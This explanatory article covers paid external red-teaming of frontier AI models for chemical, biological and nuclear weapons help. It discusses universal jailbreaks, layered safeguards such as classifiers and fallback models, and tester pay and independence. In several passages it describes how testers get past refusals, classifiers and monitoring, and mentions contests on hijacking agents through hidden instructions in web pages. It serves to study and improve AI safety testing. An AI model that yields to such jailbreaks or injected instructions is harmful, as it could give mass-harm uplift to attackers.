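# Paid outside red-teaming of frontier AI models for mass-harm instructions, and how long it takes to succeed

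## What red-teaming before release is

In red-teaming before release, a tester tries to get an unreleased AI model to give answers it should refuse to give. When the model refuses, the tester rewords the request or tries a different approach, continuing for hours or longer and recording what works. AI companies test this way for many kinds of harm, from bias in hiring advice to computer hacking. The most serious is help with killing large numbers of people, and to test for it, companies commonly bring in outside biologists, chemists, and people who break AI systems professionally.

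Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which was revoked in January 2025: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red-teamers adapt to whatever the model does, whereas an ordinary test counts the model's right answers to a fixed list of questions. Companies automate some of this work by using one AI model to generate attacks on another, but they still rely on people where judging an answer takes expert knowledge.

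Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. The weapons in question are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Biology gets most of the attention. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has remarked that every frontier developer's safety framework mentions biological risk. These models were not built for biology, but Anthropic started there because of how bad the consequences could be.

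### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which are all the measures the developer has put in place to stop misuse. Anthropic noted in a July 2026 draft scale for grading jailbreaks that some unblock only minor bad behaviour, while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, though definitions of the term differ slightly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's UK AI Security Institute, calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement for two models, uses a stricter definition, which covers any prompt, script or harness (software wrapped around the model) that lets someone use the model as if the safeguards were absent. A technique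 that unlocks three-quarters of the forbidden questions in biology but none in hacking would clearly meet the British definition, but only arguably Anthropic's. For CBRN testing, it makes sense to consider each field separately, so a universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most or all questions in a dangerous field, whether or not it works in others.

Breadth matters because one answer is not enough to make a weapon. In its May 2025 account of its safeguards against CBRN misuse, Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need substantial guidance, "involving dozens of queries over extended periods of time", which it put at weeks if not months. An attacker whose jailbreak works on only one question has to find a new jailbreak for each further question, while the company watches for this sort of behaviour. A universal jailbreak removes that work. This argument depends on the assumption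 about dozens of queries, because if a single answer could supply the one step an attacker was missing, a narrow jailbreak would be enough.

### The layers a request meets

Developers arrange their safeguards in layers. The arrangement varies by company, but a request to a well-defended model typically passes through the layers in roughly this order.

A company can offer a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic calls this trusted access.

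Next, the request may go through a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A blocked request can still get an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a request that triggered its classifiers went instead to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answered it, and the user got a notice of the switch. A tester who gets a reply to a forbidden question may therefore think the safeguards failed, when in fact the classifier worked and the reply came from the weaker model.

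If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse malicious requests. This training is part of the model, so nobody can simply switch it off as they can a classifier. A classifier may then check the answer before the user sees it, since a request that looked innocent can still produce a harmful reply.

In the last layer, the company searches stored conversations for signs of misuse and bans accounts. For Fable 5 and models of similar strength, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many separate requests, which a classifier looking at one exchange could miss. Some companies also run a bug bounty, which pays people for each qualifying flaw they report, and fix the flaws reported.

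The safeguards also affect ordinary users, because developers set classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin". Fable 5 started with such a wide margin that most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. Two months later, an update cut the biology diversions by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's testing, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Because safeguards can change a good deal within one summer while the model keeps the same name, a red-teaming result applies only to the version tested.

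A red-teaming result also depends on the channel the testers used. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, the bioweapon classifiers were off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months. Testers attacking the public product during that period could not have noticed this, however skilled they were. And when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own machines without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can undo the refusal training for little money.

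### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Accounts of red-teaming often fail to separate capability tests from safeguard tests. In a capability test, testers measure, with the safeguards off, whether the model could give real help to someone building a weapon. In a safeguard test, they attack the model with its safeguards on to see whether someone can get past them.

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A newspaper launches a puzzle assistant and forbids it to reveal the answers to Saturday's prize crossword. A tester gets past the ban in five minutes and the assistant prints a full grid, but nearly every word is wrong because it is very bad at cryptic clues. It has failed the safeguard test badly but passed the capability test, since it couldn't solve the crossword anyway. The newspaper then switches to a stronger model, which solves the puzzle in seconds when staff lift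 the ban. Outside testers spend a month trying to get the answers from the guarded version and get nothing. The new assistant passes the safeguard test and fails the capability test, and the newspaper has more to worry about than before, because only the ban now keeps the assistant from revealing the correct answers.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a capability test, for example, on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter on biological content off throughout. On questions about expert-level biology, the model scored at or near the top of all the models SecureBio had measured and beat every human expert. Its results on tasks that took several steps were strong but less conclusive. Because the filter was off, these scores are evidence about the model's knowledge and skill, but not about whether a member of the public could have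 obtained the same answers after release.

Fable 5 is a clearer example because Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, and only approved users can access it. In the system card for the pair (the developer's report on tests done at release), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the hacking tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8, so anyone testing hacking ability through the public version would have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

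A company can quickly switch off safeguards such as filters, but refusals that come from training stay in the model and can lower its score on a capability test. Testers could ask for an early version from before that training, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that such versions tend to be harder to use and less helpful, and generally do not show everything the finished model can do. A capability test can therefore underestimate how much the model knows.

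A safeguard test also can't replace a capability test. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may be a poor guide to risk, because the answers may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to follow. The institute tries to address this by comparing answers obtained through a jailbreak with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards, and it has found their accuracy to be close.

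More capable models seem to be only slightly harder to trick. The institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a standard test of scientific knowledge, with its resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for just under 10 per cent of the differences in resistance. The competition covered many sorts of malicious request, so the figure is only indirect evidence about weapons. But it agrees with the experience of the institute's own testers, who have found that the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer has put into them.

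### The early history, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI says it first used outside red-teamers for DALL-E 2, an image generator launched in 2022. The concerns then were mostly about images, including sexually explicit ones. By GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI's priorities for outside testing included the natural sciences and cybersecurity.

Anthropic published the first detailed public account of a biological red-teaming exercise in July 2023, days after it and other companies promised at the White House to run internal and external security tests. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with leading biosecurity experts over six months. Anthropic and the experts first defined which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. The experts then learned to converse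 with the model, jailbreak it and judge its answers. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public product.

By later standards the exercise mixed the two kinds of test. The model still refused some requests, since the exercise involved jailbreaking it, but part of the outer protection was missing, and the main aim was to find out what the model knew. The 150 hours, about six a week, therefore don't measure how long it took anyone to get past a refusal. They include the time the experts spent learning and assessing.

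The findings were mild by 2026 standards. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the help a would-be attacker would get beyond using the internet alone was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and that the risk might become real within two to three years. It also found that changes in training and early classifier filters reduced the harmful output, and added both to its public model.

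In November 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It has been testing frontier models since its first month.

### What has changed since

The models have become far stronger. On UK AISI's own set of open-ended biology questions, AI models first outscored people with doctorates in 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than those experts. In May 2025, just under two years after its forecast, Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would give uplift to people with a basic scientific education. Uplift is help towards causing harm beyond what someone could get without the model. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, and failing to rule out uplift is weaker evidence than observing it, but the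 forecast had been fair. A year later, the concern extended to experts. Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could, in its view, significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

So more now depends on the safeguards, which have improved, most of all against biological misuse. But UK AISI, which studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

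Governments have changed their minds more than once about who should see a model early. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release but has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI's American counterpart began as an AI safety institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

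## Who the outside testers are and who pays them

An outside tester is anyone who tests a model without being on its developer's staff. An outside tester counts as paid if the developer gives them money, or something worth money, in return for testing. A civil servant who tests models as a job does not count as paid, because none of their salary comes from the developer.

Many outside testers accept payment from the developer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, in cash, in credit for using the models, or both. Some organisations decline on principle.

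The phrase "third-party testing" in a system card does not show who paid for the testing. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates first-party testing by a company's own staff, second-party testing by contractors, and third-party testing by people independent of the company. OpenAI calls its assessors third parties, but the contract excerpts it has published use the word "Supplier" for the assessor. Under the *FLARE-AI* definitions, an assessor working under such a contract is a second party.

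Some people test in more than one capacity. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He also probes chatbots independently, and he shared some of those conversations with reporters for The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). It therefore makes more sense to ask who paid for each piece of work than to sort people into paid and unpaid. Prize contests are also hard to classify, because the organiser hands out the prizes but AI developers may have put up the money. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. The team's members are still outside testers because they work for METR.

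The table sorts the main kinds of tester by the source of their money and by whether they earn anything when their attacks fail.

| Tester | Source of the money | Income if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist hired for subject knowledge | Developer | Yes |
| Freelance jailbreaker | Developer, or a firm working for it | Depends on the contract |
| Contest entrant | Often developers, through the organiser | None |
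| Bounty hunter | Developer | None |
| Contracted organisation | Developer, sometimes donors as well | Yes |
| Government tester | Taxpayers | Yes |

How testers are paid, shown in the last column, affects how much anyone can learn from a failed search. A contest entrant who is making no progress may well give up early, and probably nobody will have recorded the hours they spent. A contractor on a fee can afford to keep going and to write down what didn't work.

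### Scientists

For GPT-4, OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts, who each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, and most had earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, each expert would have earned between $1,000 and $4,000, and the whole team $200,000 at most. Only part of that money paid for weapons-related testing. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, tested the model's chemistry, while others looked for prejudice, plagiarism or help with financial crime.

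Scientists like White can spot a fatal mistake in a fluent answer that would look correct to a layperson. They can also tell whether the correct parts are in any textbook or are the sort of thing people normally learn only in a laboratory.

But people don't learn how to get past a model's refusals by working in a laboratory. The biosecurity experts whom Anthropic brought in for its 2023 exercise had to learn to jailbreak as part of the job. OpenAI avoids this problem by giving experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on such a model, then score how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI rightly keeps this kind of capability test separate from red-teaming.

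Specialists also find mostly what they know to look for, so the results depend on who is on the panel. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher on the GPT-4 team, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. A panel that worked only in English would have missed this. Most of the team came from the United States and Europe, and Murgia found only one African member, a lawyer from Nairobi.

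AI companies sometimes disagree with specialists about whether an answer is dangerous. When Esvelt and other scientists showed The New York Times some conversations that worried them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the answers lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm.

### Jailbreakers, contests and bounties

Freelance jailbreakers such as Valen Tagliabue are good at getting models to answer prohibited requests, but many of them can't tell whether the chemistry a model produces would work. They don't need a scientific education, or even a technical one. The best performer on the original Arena, a website where people compete to trick AI models into breaking their rules, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

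Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena and helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. It opened the site in September 2024, and the site's chat channel grew to about 15,000 members. Gray Swan advertised $40,000 in bounties for its 2024 championship, and a month-long contest held with UK AISI in spring 2025 paid out $171,800. Fortune reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, sponsored $300,000 in prizes for the contest that opened in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

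Of the two larger contests, the 2025 one concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and the 2026 one is about hijacking agents through instructions hidden in web pages and other material they read. Neither was about weapons instructions, so the prizes indicate what jailbreaking skill earns in general, which isn't much. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts in the spring contest, of which 62,000 succeeded. The prize money averages less than $3 per success and about ten cents per attempt, but the organisers did not divide it evenly, and the best contestants will have earned far more.

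One contestant, Kameron Bettridge, made $10,000 in almost a year on the Arena, according to Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*. Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, entered more than 1,000 challenges, so he averaged under $10 for each. He has a well-paid job and competes as a hobby, which he says he started because he enjoyed watching the models fail.

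Gray Swan invites the strongest contestants from the public contests to work on testing contracts. It also runs private arenas for the developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024, testers only had to talk a chatbot into saying something forbidden, but to attack an agent they have to set up a realistic environment for it to act in, which takes more technical knowledge. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of practice.

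The developer pays bounty hunters directly, and its own staff decide whether they have earned the reward. OpenAI's job advert *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes this process for its biology bounty. The specialist reviews applications, invites known experts, and checks each eligible submission before any award for severity, likely impact, novelty and whether OpenAI can fix the flaw. A biologist therefore reads the answers the jailbreaker has obtained, which makes up for the jailbreaker's lack of biological expertise. OpenAI wants applicants with at least eight years of technical experience with CBRN hazards and "an adversarial mindset", which suggests that finding both skills in one person would be useful.

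### Contracted organisations

An organisation can put a chemist and a jailbreaker on the same team, build its own tools, and apply what it learned from one company's model to the next company's. But it may lack breadth, because most of these organisations specialise, and few of them specialise in biology.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, mainly tests for other dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to work out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud and to recommend ways of preventing this, according to the news site The Information. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American government institutes had tested its o3 model before release. It had given the outside assessors early versions of o3 and the versions it was considering for launch.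 METR is best known for measuring how much work a model can do unaided, and Apollo for studying whether models deceive people. A long list of testers in a system card may therefore include only one or two who looked at biological weapons. SecureBio, which ran the capability test on GPT-5.5, is one of the few outside testers that work mainly on biology.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tests whether models will help with weapons and publishes its own ranking. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four leading models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with a chemical, biological or computer attack. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. FAR.AI named the weak models as well as the strong ones, which an organisation concerned only with pleasing developers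 would be unlikely to do.

Donations can make an organisation somewhat less dependent on its clients. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Little of that will fund testing for weapons instructions, since METR mostly plans to study what AI systems might do on their own. The sum is still large for this field, and several times what the United States gives its own testing body in a year.

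### Government testers

UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The government has backed it with £360 million, or about $480 million. CAISI, its American counterpart, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the British one seems to be total funding rather than a single year's, but UK AISI is clearly much better funded.

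Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a computer scientist who leads the institute's red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic but sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to possibly $900 billion.

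A government team has advantages that a contractor can't easily match. UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies and has tested models from all the leading developers over several years. It argues that outside testers have no conflict of interest, even over which risks to look for. Unlike a contractor answering a client's question, a government team can choose questions the developer would rather avoid. However, UK AISI considers the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

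Government testers lack power. UK AISI can't regulate anyone, and companies don't tell its researchers how they trained their models. Like a contractor, it depends on developers for access to models before release. Developers pay neither government body, but both depend on politicians. The Trump administration, for example, asked American companies to stop sharing new models with the British. The public also sees only some of the results, because UK AISI shares much of its research only with the companies and certain government agencies.

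### The strain of the work

Testers have to imagine atrocities in detail, and the model sometimes helps them do it. David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who had advised the federal government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for its developer in the summer of 2025. He told The New York Times that it had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, with a cunning he found chilling. He went for a walk to clear his head. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and could not publicly name the company.

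Worry about consequences adds to the strain. Esvelt and other scientists fear that publicity about these risks could help an attacker, but they also hope it will push companies to make their products safer. A scientist in the Midwest who shared his findings with the newspaper asked not to be named because he feared for his career. OpenAI asks applicants for its biosafety post to be resilient when dealing with such material. The strain depends on the task, however. Bettridge was amused when models failed, but he was trying to extract song lyrics and medical records, which are less distressing.

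### The independence problem

Leonard Tang co-founded Haize Labs, a testing company, partly because he felt that nobody should take AI developers at their word about safety. He told Sherwood News that someone needed to test models while "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for its red-teaming of GPT-4o. A company that refused all paid work from developers might never see an unreleased model, so it is hard to work in this field without depending on them.

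One objection to paid testing is that the developer chooses the tester. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get a top rating for a bundle of mortgages from one agency could try another. The agencies knew this, and risky bundles ended up with top ratings.

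The developer also pays. OpenAI states that no payment ever depends on the results of an assessment, but testers may still hope for another contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on a developer for future work or become close to its staff.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers, it is also up to developers what testers examine, with what access and for how long. It says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths likely to yield the most useful results. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a developer who sets the scope can exclude important questions, and that whoever grants access has a veto in practice. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a new model, when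 they used to get weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary, and said testers have to stay on developers' "good side."

The developer may also control what testers publish. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI require testers to submit any publication about the work for written approval. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the tester's own work based on it, and the terms of the contract. Most of the restrictions lapse after two years, and at least one of the contracts lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the publicly released version of the model. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published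 reports after such a review. Some control is necessary because a full account of a successful test could help an attacker, but the company that exercises it also has the most to lose from a bad report. Relman thought the safeguards his client added after his test were insufficient, but because he can't name the product, outsiders can't check whether it has improved.

Critics conclude that the public gets a more favourable picture than the testers' work justifies. All four premises are largely true, but they establish a motive for leniency and do not show that any particular tester has been lenient. They also apply more to one of developers' two uses of red-teaming than to the other. A company that wants to fix flaws before launch has every reason to hire people who will find them, because a flaw that an attacker discovers later will do it more harm. As long as the report stays private, the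 company gains a good deal from a strict red team, unlike a bank, which gained nothing from a strict rating agency. The comparison with credit ratings becomes much closer when the company tells the public that outside experts attacked its model and failed, because it then benefits, as the bank did, from a good result whether or not the result is accurate.

Before release only the developer has the model, so outside testers need its cooperation. Defenders of the present system point this out, but it doesn't explain why the developer should pick the testers or approve their reports. Regulators can send someone in to read a bank's accounts even though the bank holds them. In Britain, the financial regulator can appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay.

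The defenders also point out that a tester's reputation depends on finding flaws. A red-teamer who never breaks anything won't get much work, and earns nothing on the Arena. This argument is strong for jailbreakers, because anyone with access can check their successes by trying them. It is weaker for a tester who reports that a model seems safe. Like the rating agencies, that tester has a reputation to protect, but it may take years for anyone to find out that the report was wrong.

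Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator, rather than the developers, would choose the testers, assign them to companies and pay them. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the proposal, but similar arrangements exist elsewhere. American drug companies, for example, have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their clinical trials. The fund would answer the objections about choice and payment, but access and publication would still need separate rules.

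So far, the developers have preferred to give evaluators more access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible but thought the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

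Embedded testers should learn far more than testers given a few days with a shared connection. They will also get to know the people whose work they are judging, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists this among the things likely to soften their findings. It suggests rotating evaluators between reviews, or making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors, as nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already do.

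Outside testing is voluntary for now, though some American states have begun to legislate. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official recognition as independent verifiers, but developers do not have to use them.

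## How a round of testing is run

Because outside testing is still mostly voluntary, each developer designs its own rounds. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs them. The company first decides which risks to test and who should test them. It then chooses which version of the model to share, gives the testers access and instructions, and afterwards turns their findings into tests it can repeat on later models. These decisions affect what the testers can find, so two equally skilled groups can get very different results from the same model.

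### Choosing the risks and the people

OpenAI's own staff make the first decisions, since they have seen the early test results and know how the company developed the model. They begin with threat modelling, working out who might misuse the model and how. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about who poses the risk and who would be harmed. For CBRN weapons, they suggest asking where the model's abilities would make a real difference to the speed, accuracy or cost of creating a threat.

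OpenAI went into more detail for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, to work out which steps its safeguards had to block. It keeps the details private but showed them to a few outside parties for comment. To prepare for stronger models, it also invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop. Outsiders therefore have some influence over the choice of risks, but OpenAI decides whom to consult and what to do with their advice.

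Testers can easily miss a danger that the planners have ranked low. OpenAI puts biology ahead of chemistry in its capability tests because a biological attack could do more harm, and it uses the biology results to rate the model on both. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but a model that was mediocre at biology and unusually good at chemistry could be rated too low.

Once the company has chosen the risks, it knows roughly which scientists, jailbreakers or organisations to recruit. Staff testers often go first, to tell the outsiders where to look. Ahmad and colleagues also raise a problem of fairness. Many recruits have research or business interests, and a month with an unreleased model gives them a month's lead over their competitors.

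### Which version the testers get

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Testers can work before release on a version with none, some, or most of its safety measures, or they can test the product after launch.

Testing an early version of the model gives the company time to act on the results. But the company keeps changing the model, so testers may break a version that is never released. It is worse if testers find nothing alarming and the model then gets better at biology in the last weeks of training, because their report will reassure people even though it describes a less capable model than the one released.

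A near-final version is much closer to what the public will get, but the launch may be only days away, leaving little time for fixes. Ahmad and colleagues warn that versions available before release may also not have the monitoring and account bans that the finished product has. Without these, a tester can make hundreds of failed attempts from one account, while a real attacker might be banned after a few. Only the released product has every layer of protection, but by then attackers can use it too.

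Safeguards also make a big difference to the results of capability tests. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people normally pick up in a laboratory. Astra answered 63 per cent of them correctly, but its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The company's warning level for this test is 80 per cent, so whether Astra reaches it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Nobody knows how many of the refused questions Astra could have answered, and its true score is probably between 63 and 90 per cent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculation. For its most advanced biology tests, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version, which gives a cleaner measure of ability.

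Testers also vary in how much they can see of what happens to their requests. A tester who gets nothing useful from the public product may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the answer. OpenAI gave some of Astra's outside testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, so they could see how far each attempt got and work on the layer that stopped it. OpenAI calls this "grey-box" access; with black-box access, testers see only what a customer sees. OpenAI's own red-teamers can also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal rules for the safeguards.

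Attacks are easier when testers can see which requests the safeguards block. A failed attack under these conditions is stronger evidence that the safeguards work, but a successful one is weaker evidence of danger, because an ordinary attacker would have had to find the same route without that help. A report is therefore hard to interpret if it leaves out what the testers could see.

### Access and instructions

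OpenAI has given testers access in several ways. An API lets software send requests directly to the model, which suits testers who want to try thousands of variations. The ordinary chat product is slower but shows what a customer would encounter. OpenAI has also used platforms that display several of the model's answers to the same prompt side by side. Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so this helps testers see whether a dangerous answer was a fluke.

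Testers get written instructions, which may describe the model and its safeguards, list the most important risks and explain how to record results. OpenAI often keeps the instructions open-ended when it is looking for risks nobody has thought of. To check a known danger, it may give testers a fixed scenario and a set form for their findings.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the wording of these instructions matters. The researchers first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words, and some never explained what counted as harmful.

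They then ran an experiment with AI models in place of human testers. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Gray Swan and UK AISI, and had an AI model rewrite them. Each new version named one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five models whose weights are public. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a usable result. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

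| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples included | 21.7% |
| No worked examples | 14.4% |
| Harm defined explicitly | 15.1% |
| No explicit definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

For physical harm, the category closest to weapons, the attacker's success rate fell from 14.6 per cent with the vaguest wording of the danger to 12.5 per cent with the most specific. Against the largest of the five models, which had strong safeguards, it fell from 13.9 to 5.3 per cent. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe danger triggers refusals that broader requests avoid.

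The study's strongest evidence is on the level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts may explain the differences. Even the result on detail may arise because vague instructions led the attacker to ask for milder things, which a model provides more readily, and the success rate counts a mild success the same as a severe one. A biologist who has to investigate one particular pathogen may succeed less often than a colleague who can choose what to investigate, and still find something far more serious.

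Human experts may also react differently from an AI attacker, since they know the field and can ask the organisers what they meant. The researchers found the same main patterns when they used a stronger model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target. The wording of instructions very likely affects people too. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them, because an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". In the Astra card, OpenAI summarises the aim of its outside jailbreak testing but does not print the instructions.

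### From findings to repeatable tests

OpenAI's testers each document their findings, usually in a set format. A typical entry contains the prompt, the model's answer, the kind of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for the rating. The reasons are important because the staff who read the report may know less about the subject than the tester. Ahmad and colleagues expect rating to get harder as models improve, because expert-level answers need experts to judge them.

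Staff then review the entries and decide which answers broke the company's rules. Sometimes no rule covers an answer, and they have to write one or decide that the answer was acceptable. A tester and a developer can therefore disagree about whether an answer was a failure even when they agree about what the model did.

The company then turns the useful findings into an automatic test. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers and had GPT-4 write many more like them. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused the forbidden requests or made them harmless before generating an image. A company can run a test like this on every new version much more quickly and cheaply than it could bring back the original testers.

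By 2026, AI models were also writing many of the attacks. OpenAI has a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that its automated attackers wrote to get past earlier models. Astra resisted 98 per cent of the prompts in the most severe biology category, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 10 per cent, both without the production classifiers. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat models like Sol. Still, Astra had not simply memorised the attacks, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

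A fixed test can show that a company has closed the gaps it knows about, but it won't include new kinds of attack. Ahmad and colleagues recommend automating the routine work so that people can spend their time where they are most useful.

### Four ways to organise a round

A developer can invite individual testers, contract an organisation, give a government team access or offer a bounty. Large developers combine these methods, which have different strengths.

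| Format | When it usually happens | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited group | Before release | Covers many subjects and backgrounds | Each person has little time, and few are good at jailbreaking |
| Contracted organisation | Before release, often for several models in a row | Builds up tools and knowledge of the safeguards | May know only some of the dangers well |
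| Government team | Before release, if the developer agrees | Can choose its own questions and draw on secret information | Cannot insist on more time or access |
| Bounty | After release, in OpenAI's 2025 biology programmes | Tests the complete product | Leaves little public record of failed attempts |

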